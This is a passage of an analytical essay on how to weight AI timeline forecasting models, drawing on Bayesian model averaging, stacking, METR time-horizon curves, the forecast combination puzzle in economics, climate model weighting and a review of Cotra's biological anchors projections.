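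The long record of failure to build AGI distinguishes well between Davidson's rules, but the five models already incorporate it. His published distribution assumes no AGI by the end of 2020, and Cotra's model projects forward from the time she built it, so it gives no probability for AI arriving in 1975. When Epoch AI's staff chose their weights, they also knew that AI had not arrived. Multiplying those weights by the probability of failure since 1956 would count the same years twice.

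Davidson guards against this by requiring that the initial weights ignore the failure so far. A rule that made early success likely must not start with a low weight for that reason, since the update will penalise it anyway. This is hard for someone who knows the outcome. Davidson sometimes adjusts his inputs until the outputs look reasonable. He also treats the big shift towards "AGI is impossible" under high first-trial probabilities as a strong reason to prefer values below 1/20. Some of the evidence from failure may therefore have entered his priors before the formula used it.

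To avoid part of this problem, Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the 20th century, applying his method to each, and checking whether its probabilities were well calibrated. This would give the method something like a track record, although whoever chose the inputs would still know which technologies had succeeded.

The models' different targets can also reverse the direction of an update. Cotra forecasts TAI, while Davidson forecasts AGI. Suppose that by 2030 AI has transformed the economy but still fails at some tasks that people manage easily. Then TAI has arrived and AGI has not. Cotra gave the first outcome a probability of 8%, and Davidson gave the second 94%. If the analyst enters these figures as the likelihoods, the relative weight on biological anchors falls from 0.64 to 0.13. If AGI had arrived too, the weight would have risen to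 0.70. The fall to 0.13 is absurd, because biological anchors loses weight for giving a low probability to an event that Davidson's model did not forecast.

### How parameter priors affect the weights

Even if two models forecast the same event from the same data, their marginal likelihoods depend on how each modeller spread prior probability over the unknown parameters, which is often a nearly arbitrary choice.

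In Davidson's model, the number of virtual successes controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimated chance of success. The figures above use 1, but he considers anything from 0.5 to 1 reasonable. With 0.5, the 1/10 rule still gives the first year a 10% chance, but more of the prior probability falls on very small values of p, so the probability of 70 failures under that rule rises from 0.11 to 0.24. If both rules use 0.5, the new weight on the 1/10 rule is 0.20 instead of 0.11, so moving from one acceptable setting to another nearly doubles the weight.

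The effect can be far larger. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, by Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman, gives the example of a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. A modeller who knows little about it might choose a normal prior centred on 0 with a scale of 10, 100 or 1000. All three priors are nearly flat over that range, so the fitted models make almost the same predictions. But the wider priors put more probability on values that fit the data badly, which lowers the average likelihood. Changing the scale from 10 to 100 or 1000 therefore reduces the model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly 10 or 100, respectively.

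Timeline models have many such parameters, including the computation needed for TAI and the dates for brain scanning. If a modeller widened these distributions to reflect the uncertainty more honestly, the model could lose a great deal of weight even though its fitted predictions hardly changed.

### Stacking, for when every model is wrong

Like Epoch AI's mixture, Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. The statisticians Bernardo and Smith sorted problems by whether this holds. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one. In an M-complete problem, the analyst has a better model in mind but works with the list because it is easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, the true model is missing from the list and nobody can write it down.

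AI timelines are M-open, because no one can specify the true process that will lead to transformative AI. Even Davidson calls his assumption of a constant chance per trial unrealistic. He defends his framework by arguing that it yields sensible distributions over the total effort needed, whether or not research works like a series of coin tosses.

Outside the M-closed case, Bayesian model averaging gives all the weight to the single model closest to the truth as data accumulate, even when a combination would predict better. Suppose it rains on 500 days out of 1,000, and that model A always gives a 40% chance of rain while model B always gives 70%. The data are (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹, times more probable under A, so Bayesian model averaging would forecast 40% for the next day. Giving A a weight of two thirds and B one third would forecast 50%, which matches the observed frequency.

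Stacking finds this better combination. It chooses the weights directly for how well the mixture predicts, by maximising

(1/n) × Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where n is the number of outcomes, yᵢ is one of them and y₋ᵢ stands for all the rest. Each model is fitted n times, leaving out a different outcome each time, and the formula uses the probability it then gives to the missing outcome. Yao and his co-authors recommend this method for M-open problems. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for choosing models by such held-out predictions when the truth is not on the list.

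Stacking doesn't need any of the models to be true, and because it scores predictions after fitting, it is usually much less sensitive to wide parameter priors. But it needs many outcomes, and the arrival of TAI will provide at most one. With a single outcome, the formula gives all the weight to whichever model made that outcome most probable. If 2030 ended without TAI, that would be the brain emulation model, which gave this result a probability of 99% but which Epoch AI's staff hardly trusted. If TAI arrived by then, it would be biological anchors, which gave that a probability of only 8%.

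### Comparing growth curves on METR's data

These methods are more useful for comparing parts of models that do share data. Some timeline models extrapolate METR's time horizon, so each needs a curve for how the horizon grows. METR has tested many AI systems on the same suite of about 230 tasks, which provides plenty of results for testing every candidate curve's predictions.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used Bayesian methods to compare four curves on these results. The exponential curve has a constant doubling time, the quadratic curve speeds up, the power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. Moss scored them by leave-one-out prediction, as in stacking. The totals differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, and Moss judged the fits equally good. The curves' forecasts for tasks that an AI system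 completes half the time differ much more.

| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

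Moss uses a 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and writes, "Your prior matters a lot here". Equal weights on the first three curves give an average date of December 2030, and putting all the weight on the exponential curve gives a date 19 months later. Putting a quarter of the weight on the saturating curve would mean a roughly one-in-four chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

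Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date stayed close to the prior. *Think Fast* (2026) had a similar problem with a separate set of horizons, for AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential curve explained 87% of the variation, and a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, explained 82%. But that date changed a lot when the data were resampled.

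A simple way to turn such scores into weights is to exponentiate them. A difference of 6 points would then give the best curve about 400 times (e⁶) the weight of the worst. Yao and his co-authors warn that such weights ignore the uncertainty about future data, and they propose a version that allows for it.

The leave-one-out test also has a limitation that probably explains much of the tie. It hides one result at a time, and Moss's model gives every AI system its own ability score. A system's results on the other tasks determine its score quite well, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction of the missing result. But timeline forecasters want to know which curve best predicts the results of systems that do not exist yet. Testing that would mean hiding the results of every system released after some date and using each curve to predict them.

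Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, replied to Moss with a set of stacking weights. A trend with a bend in early 2024 received 64% of the weight against a straight exponential trend. Korenblit called this result "a lean, not a clear win". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, roughly when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. However, a past bend doesn't show whether growth will speed up again.

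The horizons are also very uncertain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because the errors are correlated. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) says that METR had not explored Bayesian versions of its analysis thoroughly enough to present them by March 2026, but thought they were relatively unlikely to move the estimates outside the existing intervals.

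Other comparisons of growth curves use weaker tests. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems and found that growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the error on the same data used for fitting, and only the S-curve was fitted to minimise that error, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the longest horizons much less influence. Ge and co-authors acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable, and that data alone cannot rule out either kind of growth.

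Later results offer a fairer test, since the newest system in that analysis dates from November 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's plot, which ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, still showed an exponential increase. This counts against a plateau soon after mid-2025, but not against a later one.

Nguyen and Fithian used held-out data to test a different part of the analysis: how the difficulty of a task for AI depends on the time it takes a human. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian compared this straight line with one that can bend, fitting each to four fifths of the data at a time and scoring its predictions for the remaining fifth. The bent line predicted better. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon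 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters could use the bent line in any model that uses METR's horizons, but it does not help them choose a growth curve, because the fit does not use the AI systems' release dates.

Comparisons like these can shift weight between models that extrapolate the horizon along different curves, but not between biological anchors and semi-informative priors, because neither predicts METR's results. Even among the growth curves, results from the next few years may not shift the weights much. If an AI system reached a one-month horizon in June 2028, that date would fall inside Moss's 95% intervals for the exponential, quadratic and power-law curves.

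## Equal weights in economic and climate forecasting

A forecaster who has no data for ranking the models and doesn't trust staff judgment could weight them all equally. Economists have compared equal weights with more complex schemes for more than fifty years and have found equal weights surprisingly hard to beat. Climate scientists, who also project outcomes many decades ahead, relied on equal weights for years and have since partly abandoned them.

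### The forecast combination puzzle

An economist who wants to predict next year's inflation can usually find several forecasts, along with a record of each source's past errors. Giving more weight to the sources with smaller errors often predicts inflation no better than taking a plain average.

Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) reviewed more than 200 works and found that in many studies the simple average had done best or almost best. In one large competition, forecasters applied a wide range of methods to 1,001 economic series. The organisers also combined the methods in two ways. Both combinations did well against the individual methods, and the simple average did better than the other.

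Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that extrapolates from past output growth. Combined forecasts often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to each forecast's recent performance.

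A simple average of forecasts often does better than a combination with estimated weights. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle". It is puzzling because equal weights are one of the options, so the best weights should never do worse. But Winkler and Makridakis tested five procedures for estimating weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983), and two of them beat the average.

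### What it costs to estimate a weight

Suppose that two forecasters predict inflation without any systematic bias. Forecaster 1's errors have variance σ₁², forecaster 2's have variance σ₂², and the correlation between them is ρ. If forecaster 1 gets weight w and forecaster 2 gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combined forecast is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is smallest when

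w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If both forecasters are equally accurate, w* is one half whatever the correlation. If one is much worse and their errors are highly correlated, w* can fall outside 0 to 1, in which case the best combination subtracts part of the worse forecast.

If forecasters 1 and 2 have typical errors of 1 and 1.1 percentage points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the optimal weight on forecaster 1 is 0.66/1.11, or about 0.59.

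| Forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 alone | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.828 |
| True optimal weight | 0.818 |
| Weight estimated from 30 past forecasts | about 0.845 |

Equal weights achieve about 95% of the possible improvement over forecaster 1 alone. The optimal weight would achieve the rest, but it depends on the true variances and correlation, which an analyst has to estimate from past errors. With 30 past forecasts, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.16 and could easily come out at 0.43 or 0.75. Either value would make the combined forecast worse than the plain average.

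If the estimated weight is right on average and unrelated to the new errors, it adds its variance times (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) to the smallest possible error variance. Equal weights add (w* − ½)² times the same quantity. The estimated weight therefore gives more accurate forecasts than equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between w* and ½. In this example that distance is 0.09, and the analyst would need about 80 past forecasts, or 20 years of quarterly ones, to get the standard error that low.

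Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this kind of estimation error, based on a small simulation and a reanalysis of a study by Stock and Watson. They also supported the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights, which leaves fewer quantities to get wrong. They judged the simple average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example to be of "no practical significance".

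Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derived the effect mathematically and measured it in simulations modelled on those of Smith and Wallis. For each setting they generated a million series of 31 values, used the first 30 to estimate a weight, and used that weight to combine two forecasts of the last value. Two of their settings show how much the result depends on whether the forecasts are equally good.

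| Accuracy of the two forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated optimal weight | Estimated weight, ignoring correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1.032 | 1.067 | 1.034 |
| Very different | 2.706 | 2.284 | 2.320 |

Measured by error variance, where lower is better, the estimated optimal weight did 3% worse than equal weights when the forecasts were similar and about 16% better when they were very different. In the second case, the two forecasts had error variances of roughly 5.3 and 2.3, and the plain average was less accurate than the better forecast alone.

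*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes that estimation error is the explanation. It argues that estimating the weights adds almost no noise to the usual comparisons of accuracy. Most of the noise comes from fitting the underlying models, and it can easily hide even large differences between two sets of weights. If so, some studies that found no benefit from better weights may have been unable to detect it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that a related result contradicts the one from Claeskens and colleagues. This disagreement is little help to a forecaster with only a short record, who can't rely on a benefit that researchers can't detect.

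Newer methods have narrowed the gap. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes a correction that makes poorly performing optimal weights competitive again. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) studied a case where weights should help, because the best model changes as an epidemic grows, peaks and declines. They combined 10 models of daily American cases over three waves, forecasting 5 to 30 days ahead, and tried three rules that keep shifting weight towards models that have recently done well.

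Versions of two of the rules had the best average scores for their probability forecasts. These versions improved the uncertainty ranges more clearly than the central forecasts, and the unweighted average remained competitive in several settings. Karami and colleagues also used the final, corrected case counts. A forecaster working during the epidemic would have set the weights from provisional counts, which might have made the adaptive rules look worse.

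### What the economic evidence leaves out

These studies all use forecasts that could be checked against outcomes. The researchers used those outcomes both to measure how well the average did and to estimate the competing weights from past errors. The puzzle is therefore about equal weights beating weights estimated from past errors, which nobody can estimate for timeline models. The evidence doesn't show that equal weights would beat weights from expert judgment, such as Epoch AI's.

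The break-even rule suggests that whether equal weights beat a typical respondent's weights depends on the right weight for biological anchors. The eight respondents give that model an average weight of 0.52, while equal weights on five models give it 0.20. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that the proportions among the other four models are fixed. If the right weight were 0.52, equal weights would miss it by 0.32 and respondents would typically miss it by 0.21, so a typical respondent would do better. If the right weight were 0.30, equal weights would do better, missing by 0.10 while respondents would typically miss by about 0.31. Finding out which case applies would require outcomes that we don't have.

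The studies also mostly combine forecasts of broadly similar quality. *Forecast combinations* warns that including inaccurate methods makes the average worse, and describes a procedure that removes any model that does worse than a naive benchmark and pairs of models whose errors are highly correlated. Both steps require data on past errors. Without that data, a forecaster who weights timeline models equally has to assume that every model is good enough to include. In Claeskens and colleagues' simulation of very different forecasts, a similar assumption reduced accuracy more than estimating the weights did.

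Some methods start from equal weights and move away only as far as the data justify. With no data, such a method stays at equal weights. That result doesn't support equal weights, because the user chose the starting point. A user who started from the staff's average weights would also stay there.

### One model, one vote in climate science

Climate projections for 2100, like forecasts of TAI for 2100, cannot yet be checked against what happens. Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and for years climate scientists usually summarised the results with an unweighted average across models, an approach they call "one model, one vote" or "model democracy".

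The sixth round, CMIP6, made equal weighting hard to defend. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) compared 27 models by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C and exceeded 4.5°C in ten models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded in 2021, from several kinds of evidence, that the true value was likely between 2.5 and 4°C. Several of the most sensitive models also simulated faster warming in recent decades than was observed.

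The IPCC therefore based its main projections of global temperature on the models, observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity, instead of using the models' raw average. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, warned that researchers would overstate future warming if they kept weighting all the CMIP6 models equally.

Poor models are only half of the problem. Centres borrow code from each other, and some submit several versions of one model. A centre that submits three versions gets three votes, even if they share nearly all their errors. Knutti and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed a formula that deals with both problems:

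wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's simulation of the past and the observations. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The constant σ_D sets how quickly weight falls with poor fit, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

The numerator is larger for models that fit the observations better. A model at distance σ_D from the observations scores exp(−1), or 0.37, while one at twice that distance scores exp(−4), or 0.018, about a twentieth as much. With a very large σ_D, every model would score close to 1, and fit would hardly affect the weights.

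The denominator counts how many similar models there are, including the model itself. If a model resembles no other, the sum is close to 0 and the model keeps its full weight. For two identical models, Sᵢⱼ is 0, so the other copy adds exp(0) = 1 and the denominator is 2. Each copy gets half the weight that the model would have had without the duplicate, so together they count as one model. If the two were instead a distance σ_S apart, each would get 1/1.37, or 0.73, of its full weight, and together they would count as 1.46 models.

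Knutti and colleagues found that weighted models projected faster loss of Arctic sea ice than unweighted ones, with less spread. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner et al., 2020) applied the same approach to global temperature. Under a very-high-emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and the end of this century from 4.1 to 3.7°C. Replacing one Epoch AI respondent's weights with another's can change a TAI forecast much more, because timeline models disagree far more about TAI than climate models do about warming.

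### Why the past is a better guide to climate

A climate model simulates the past and the future with the same equations. Increasing greenhouse gases have warmed the planet since the 1970s and will cause most of the warming to come. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska et al., 2020) found that models that warmed faster in recent decades also tended to warm faster later in the century. A model's past error therefore helps predict its future error.

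Climate scientists can also test a weighting scheme without waiting until 2100. They treat one model's simulation as the real world, weight the other models by how well they match its past, and check whether the weighted average comes closer to its future than an equally weighted average does. They repeat this with each model in turn. The test shows whether the scheme would work if reality resembled one of the models, but it can't detect an error that all of them share.

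Most timeline models have no simulated past to test in this way. Biological anchors projects hardware prices and spending, but its forecast date also depends heavily on how much computation TAI needs, which has no effect on prices before TAI arrives. Two versions of the model whose computation requirements differ by a factor of a million could therefore fit the history of computing equally well. In climate models, by contrast, the sensitivity that determines future warming has already affected the temperature record.

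Climate scientists still disagree about weighting, even though their models are based on physics. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections: Past performance no guarantee of future skill?*, tested 17 older models on 20th-century temperatures. Models that were more accurate than the full group in one period were, on average, not more accurate than it in the next. Weigel and colleagues (2010), in *Risks of Model Weighting in Multimodel Climate Projections*, used a simplified mathematical setting to show that good weights improve a projection but bad ones can easily make it worse. They concluded that equal weights may be the safer choice for many purposes. Knutti co-authored that paper seven years before he and his colleagues published their formula.

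A model can also fit the past for the wrong reasons. Particles from burning fuel cool the planet, so a model that overstates both their cooling and the warming from greenhouse gases could closely match 20th-century temperatures. It would then predict warming that is too fast once the air becomes cleaner. And if scientists adjust a model until it matches observed warming, the match is no longer an independent reason to trust it.

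The penalty for similarity is also open to dispute. Two models may resemble each other because they share code or because both are close to the truth. A formula that compares only their outputs can't distinguish these cases, so it can lower the weights of good models because they agree. Users also have to choose which variables to compare and how much similarity to penalize. A model that is bad at predicting global temperature might still be good at predicting rainfall in one region, so the best weights depend on the question.

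### Three ways to count AI models equally

Weighting Epoch AI's five models equally gives a 20% chance of TAI by 2050. But this result depends on what is counted, and other ways of counting are just as natural. One could first average the two inside-view models (47% and 25%) and the three outside-view models (11%, 8% and 8%), then average the two results, 36% and 9%. The equal-weight average would also change if somebody published two more models that copied biological anchors closely enough to give the same probabilities.

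| What gets an equal vote | Weight on biological anchors, with any copies | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five models | 0.20 | 20% | 44% |
| Each of the two groups | 0.25 | 22.5% | 51% |
| Each of seven models, including two copies | 0.43 | 28% | 54% |

If the probability rises steadily after 2050, the median is after 2100 with five models, in the late 2090s with two groups, and in the early 2090s with seven models. The seven-model figure for 2050 is almost the same as the 29% that the staff's average weights give on this table. Someone who claims to have no opinion can therefore change the answer about as much as the staff's opinions did, by choosing how to list the models.

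The usual defence of equal weights is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to prefer any of several possibilities should give them all the same probability. Its well-known weakness is that it doesn't specify which set of possibilities should get equal probabilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes. In one version of his example, the edges can be up to 2 cm long. Indifference about edge length gives a 1 in 2 chance that the next cube has an edge under 1 cm. That cube would have a volume under 1 cubic centimetre, out of a maximum of 8, so indifference about volume gives the same event a 1 in 8 chance.

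John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), tried to repair it by applying it only to possibilities that do not divide into others of the same kind. Timeline models do not meet this condition. Cotra's model combines several biological anchors, each of which could be a separate model with its own distribution of dates. Davidson's combines rules that count trials in different ways. Anyone could publish those parts as separate models, and equal weighting would then give either author's work more total weight.

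Grouping the models first limits the effect of copying but doesn't eliminate it. Adding the two copies to the inside-view group raises that group's average from 36% to 41.5% and the final figure from 22.5% to about 25%. Grouping also gives the brain emulation model a weight of 0.25, because the inside-view group has only two members before the copies are added. That is more than three times the highest weight that any of Epoch AI's staff gave it. Someone could reasonably object that emulation has little to do with current AI, or that a copied model shouldn't count twice, but both objections depend on knowing how the models work, so a person who makes them is no longer relying on indifference.

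### Compute models that share a component

Existing timeline models already overlap, though less completely than the two copies in the table. In the post *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project presents its own timeline model and compares it with earlier ones. The post explains that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both estimate the training compute needed for AGI by the same method as Cotra's biological anchors model. Both also include the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which Cotra's model lacks.

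The Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 for AGI with Davidson's original settings, GATE gives 2034 with its median settings, and biological anchors gave a median of 2052 for TAI. These are distinct models, and a formula that compared only their dates might treat them as independent. But if the comparison with the human brain that they share understates how much compute AI needs, all three dates will be too early. Their agreement that advanced AI is likely before 2060 is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each model estimated the compute requirement separately.

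The standard formula for an average shows how quickly shared errors remove the benefit of adding models. If M forecasts are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If three forecasts have independent errors with equal variance, the error variance of their equal-weight average is a third of that of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 87%, and adding more such forecasts can't bring it below 80%. Clemen cites a study by Libby and Blashfield in which most of the improvement in accuracy came from combining the first two or three forecasts. *Forecast combinations* recommends using different types of models or sources of information, because forecasters with similar methods and data tend to make the same mistakes.

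Among Epoch AI's original five models, an overly optimistic projection of hardware progress would make the dates from both biological anchors and the brain emulation model too early. The outside-view models may also share errors, for instance if current AI research differs too much from earlier technologies and economic transitions for history to be a good guide.

The similarity part of the formula from Knutti and colleagues is easier to apply to AI than the part that rewards fit, because a forecaster can look for shared components before any forecast resolves. Suppose two new compute models join the five and, like biological anchors, give TAI a 47% chance by 2050. If the forecaster leaves out the reward for fit and treats the other four models as independent of every other model, each of the three compute models gets 1/(1 + 2s) of a vote, where s is the similarity between each pair of them,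 from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

| Similarity s | Votes shared by the three compute models | TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

With s at 1, adding the copies leaves the answer the same as with the original five models, which equal weights could not guarantee. For real models, someone has to choose s. One forecaster might think the compute requirement determines most of the result in all three, and set s near 1. Another might think the speed-up from AI research matters more, since it separates GATE's date from Cotra's by almost two decades, and set s closer to 0.

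## Biological anchors and credit for predicting compute trends

Forecasters can check what a compute model assumed about chip prices, spending and algorithms before its predicted date for transformative AI arrives. About six years of data are now available for checking these assumptions in Cotra's biological anchors model, to which Epoch AI's staff gave half of their weight.

The model has two parts. One is a probability distribution over how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) system with the algorithms of 2020. The other projects how fast that training becomes affordable as chips get cheaper, companies spend more and better algorithms reduce the computation needed. The probability of TAI by a given year is the probability that someone could afford the required computation by then.

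### The anchors and their weights

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, to measure the computation needed to train transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so she compared the task with several quantities from biology.

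Three of her six anchors start from the brain's processing speed and use the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of its experience, which Cotra centred on 10^16, ten times her estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K × P^α is the number of rounds of feedback a model of that size needs. H is the "effective horizon length", the length of one round, which Epoch AI explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. That might be seconds or minutes for answering a customer's question, or months or years for learning how to pick up new skills. H multiplies the other terms, so a horizon 1,000 times longer requires 1,000 times more computation.

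| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain growing to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
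| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment, working down from the anchor that requires the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that the amount in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, because machine learning had already made good progress on tasks such as recognising objects with vastly less computation than evolution used. She put the chance for the long horizon amount or less at 80%, since that estimate is already based on cautious assumptions. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected feedback over hours or days to allow much more useful work than feedback over seconds. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training computation, which favored the short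 horizon. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because AI systems need many more examples than people do to learn a similar skill.

Unlike Epoch AI's staff, Cotra published a reason for each weight and indicated how far a reasonable critic could move some of them. She put 10% on none of the anchors being enough but could accept 25%, and she put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or those requiring less compute but could accept close to one third. Her 10% covers the possibility that every listed option is wrong, which Epoch AI's mixture leaves out. She assumed no TAI this century in that case, so her model gives at most a 90% probability of TAI by 2100.

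If 10^23 FLOP or slightly more were enough to train a transformative system, some company would probably have done so already. Cotra therefore removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP and some of it up to 10^27, which eliminated about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short horizon's. This resembles Davidson's update on years without AGI, except that Cotra used her judgment to account for the lost probability when she chose the weights.

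David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, mainly criticised Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, which also discusses a Bayesian alternative to averaging. If two anchors are independent estimates of the same quantity, one centred on 10^34 and the other on 10^38 with equal spread, the Bayesian method combines them into a single narrower curve centred on 10^36, while averaging produces a mixture with both peaks. But Cotra's weights are probabilities that a particular hypothesis describes the minimum requirement, and a mixture is the right way to combine rival hypotheses.

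### The projections and what happened

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the projections. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about some of the same inputs.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Tournament median, 2022 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
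| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 |
| Spending after 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every 8.4 years | Too early to tell |
| Price of computation after 2025 | Halves every 2.5 years | Halves every 4.1 years | Too early to tell |
| Gain from better algorithms | About 1.3 times a year | | About 3 times a year |
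| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | | 10.7 times a year |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The growth rates come from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. Alexander judged that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

The tournament forecasters had two more years of data than Cotra but did much worse on spending, since GPT-4 had already cost more in 2022 than their median for 2024. But Cotra's early figures were too high. She expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020, when GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, although her forecast also covered unreleased systems. Keeping Cotra's anchors but using the tournament's inputs would move the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

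Cotra's big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because she expected researchers to improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment explains roughly 30% of her error about algorithms, and the rest came from the source. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the hardest tasks left more room to improve.

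The figure of 3 times a year is an estimate, since nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) got about 3.5 with a different method, comparing training compute with METR's time horizon within two families of models. Both numbers are far above Cotra's. Physical compute capacity, however, grew 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, close to the 2.8 times that Cotra's figures imply after removing the gain from algorithms. But capacity is not the same as the size of the largest training run, and by Alexander's figures training runs had grown 3.6 times a year.

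### Which errors moved the date

Crox reran Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which builds on Cotra's, with Epoch AI's numbers and got AGI in 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors shows why the growth rate matters so much. It assumes that effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate, and it gives the year when compute reaches the median of each anchor.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
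|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's median was about 2050 instead of 2041 because her own spending projection slows in later years and she limited the total gain from algorithms. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms would move the medium horizon from 2041 to 2032. Correcting everything else as well would move it only about one year earlier.

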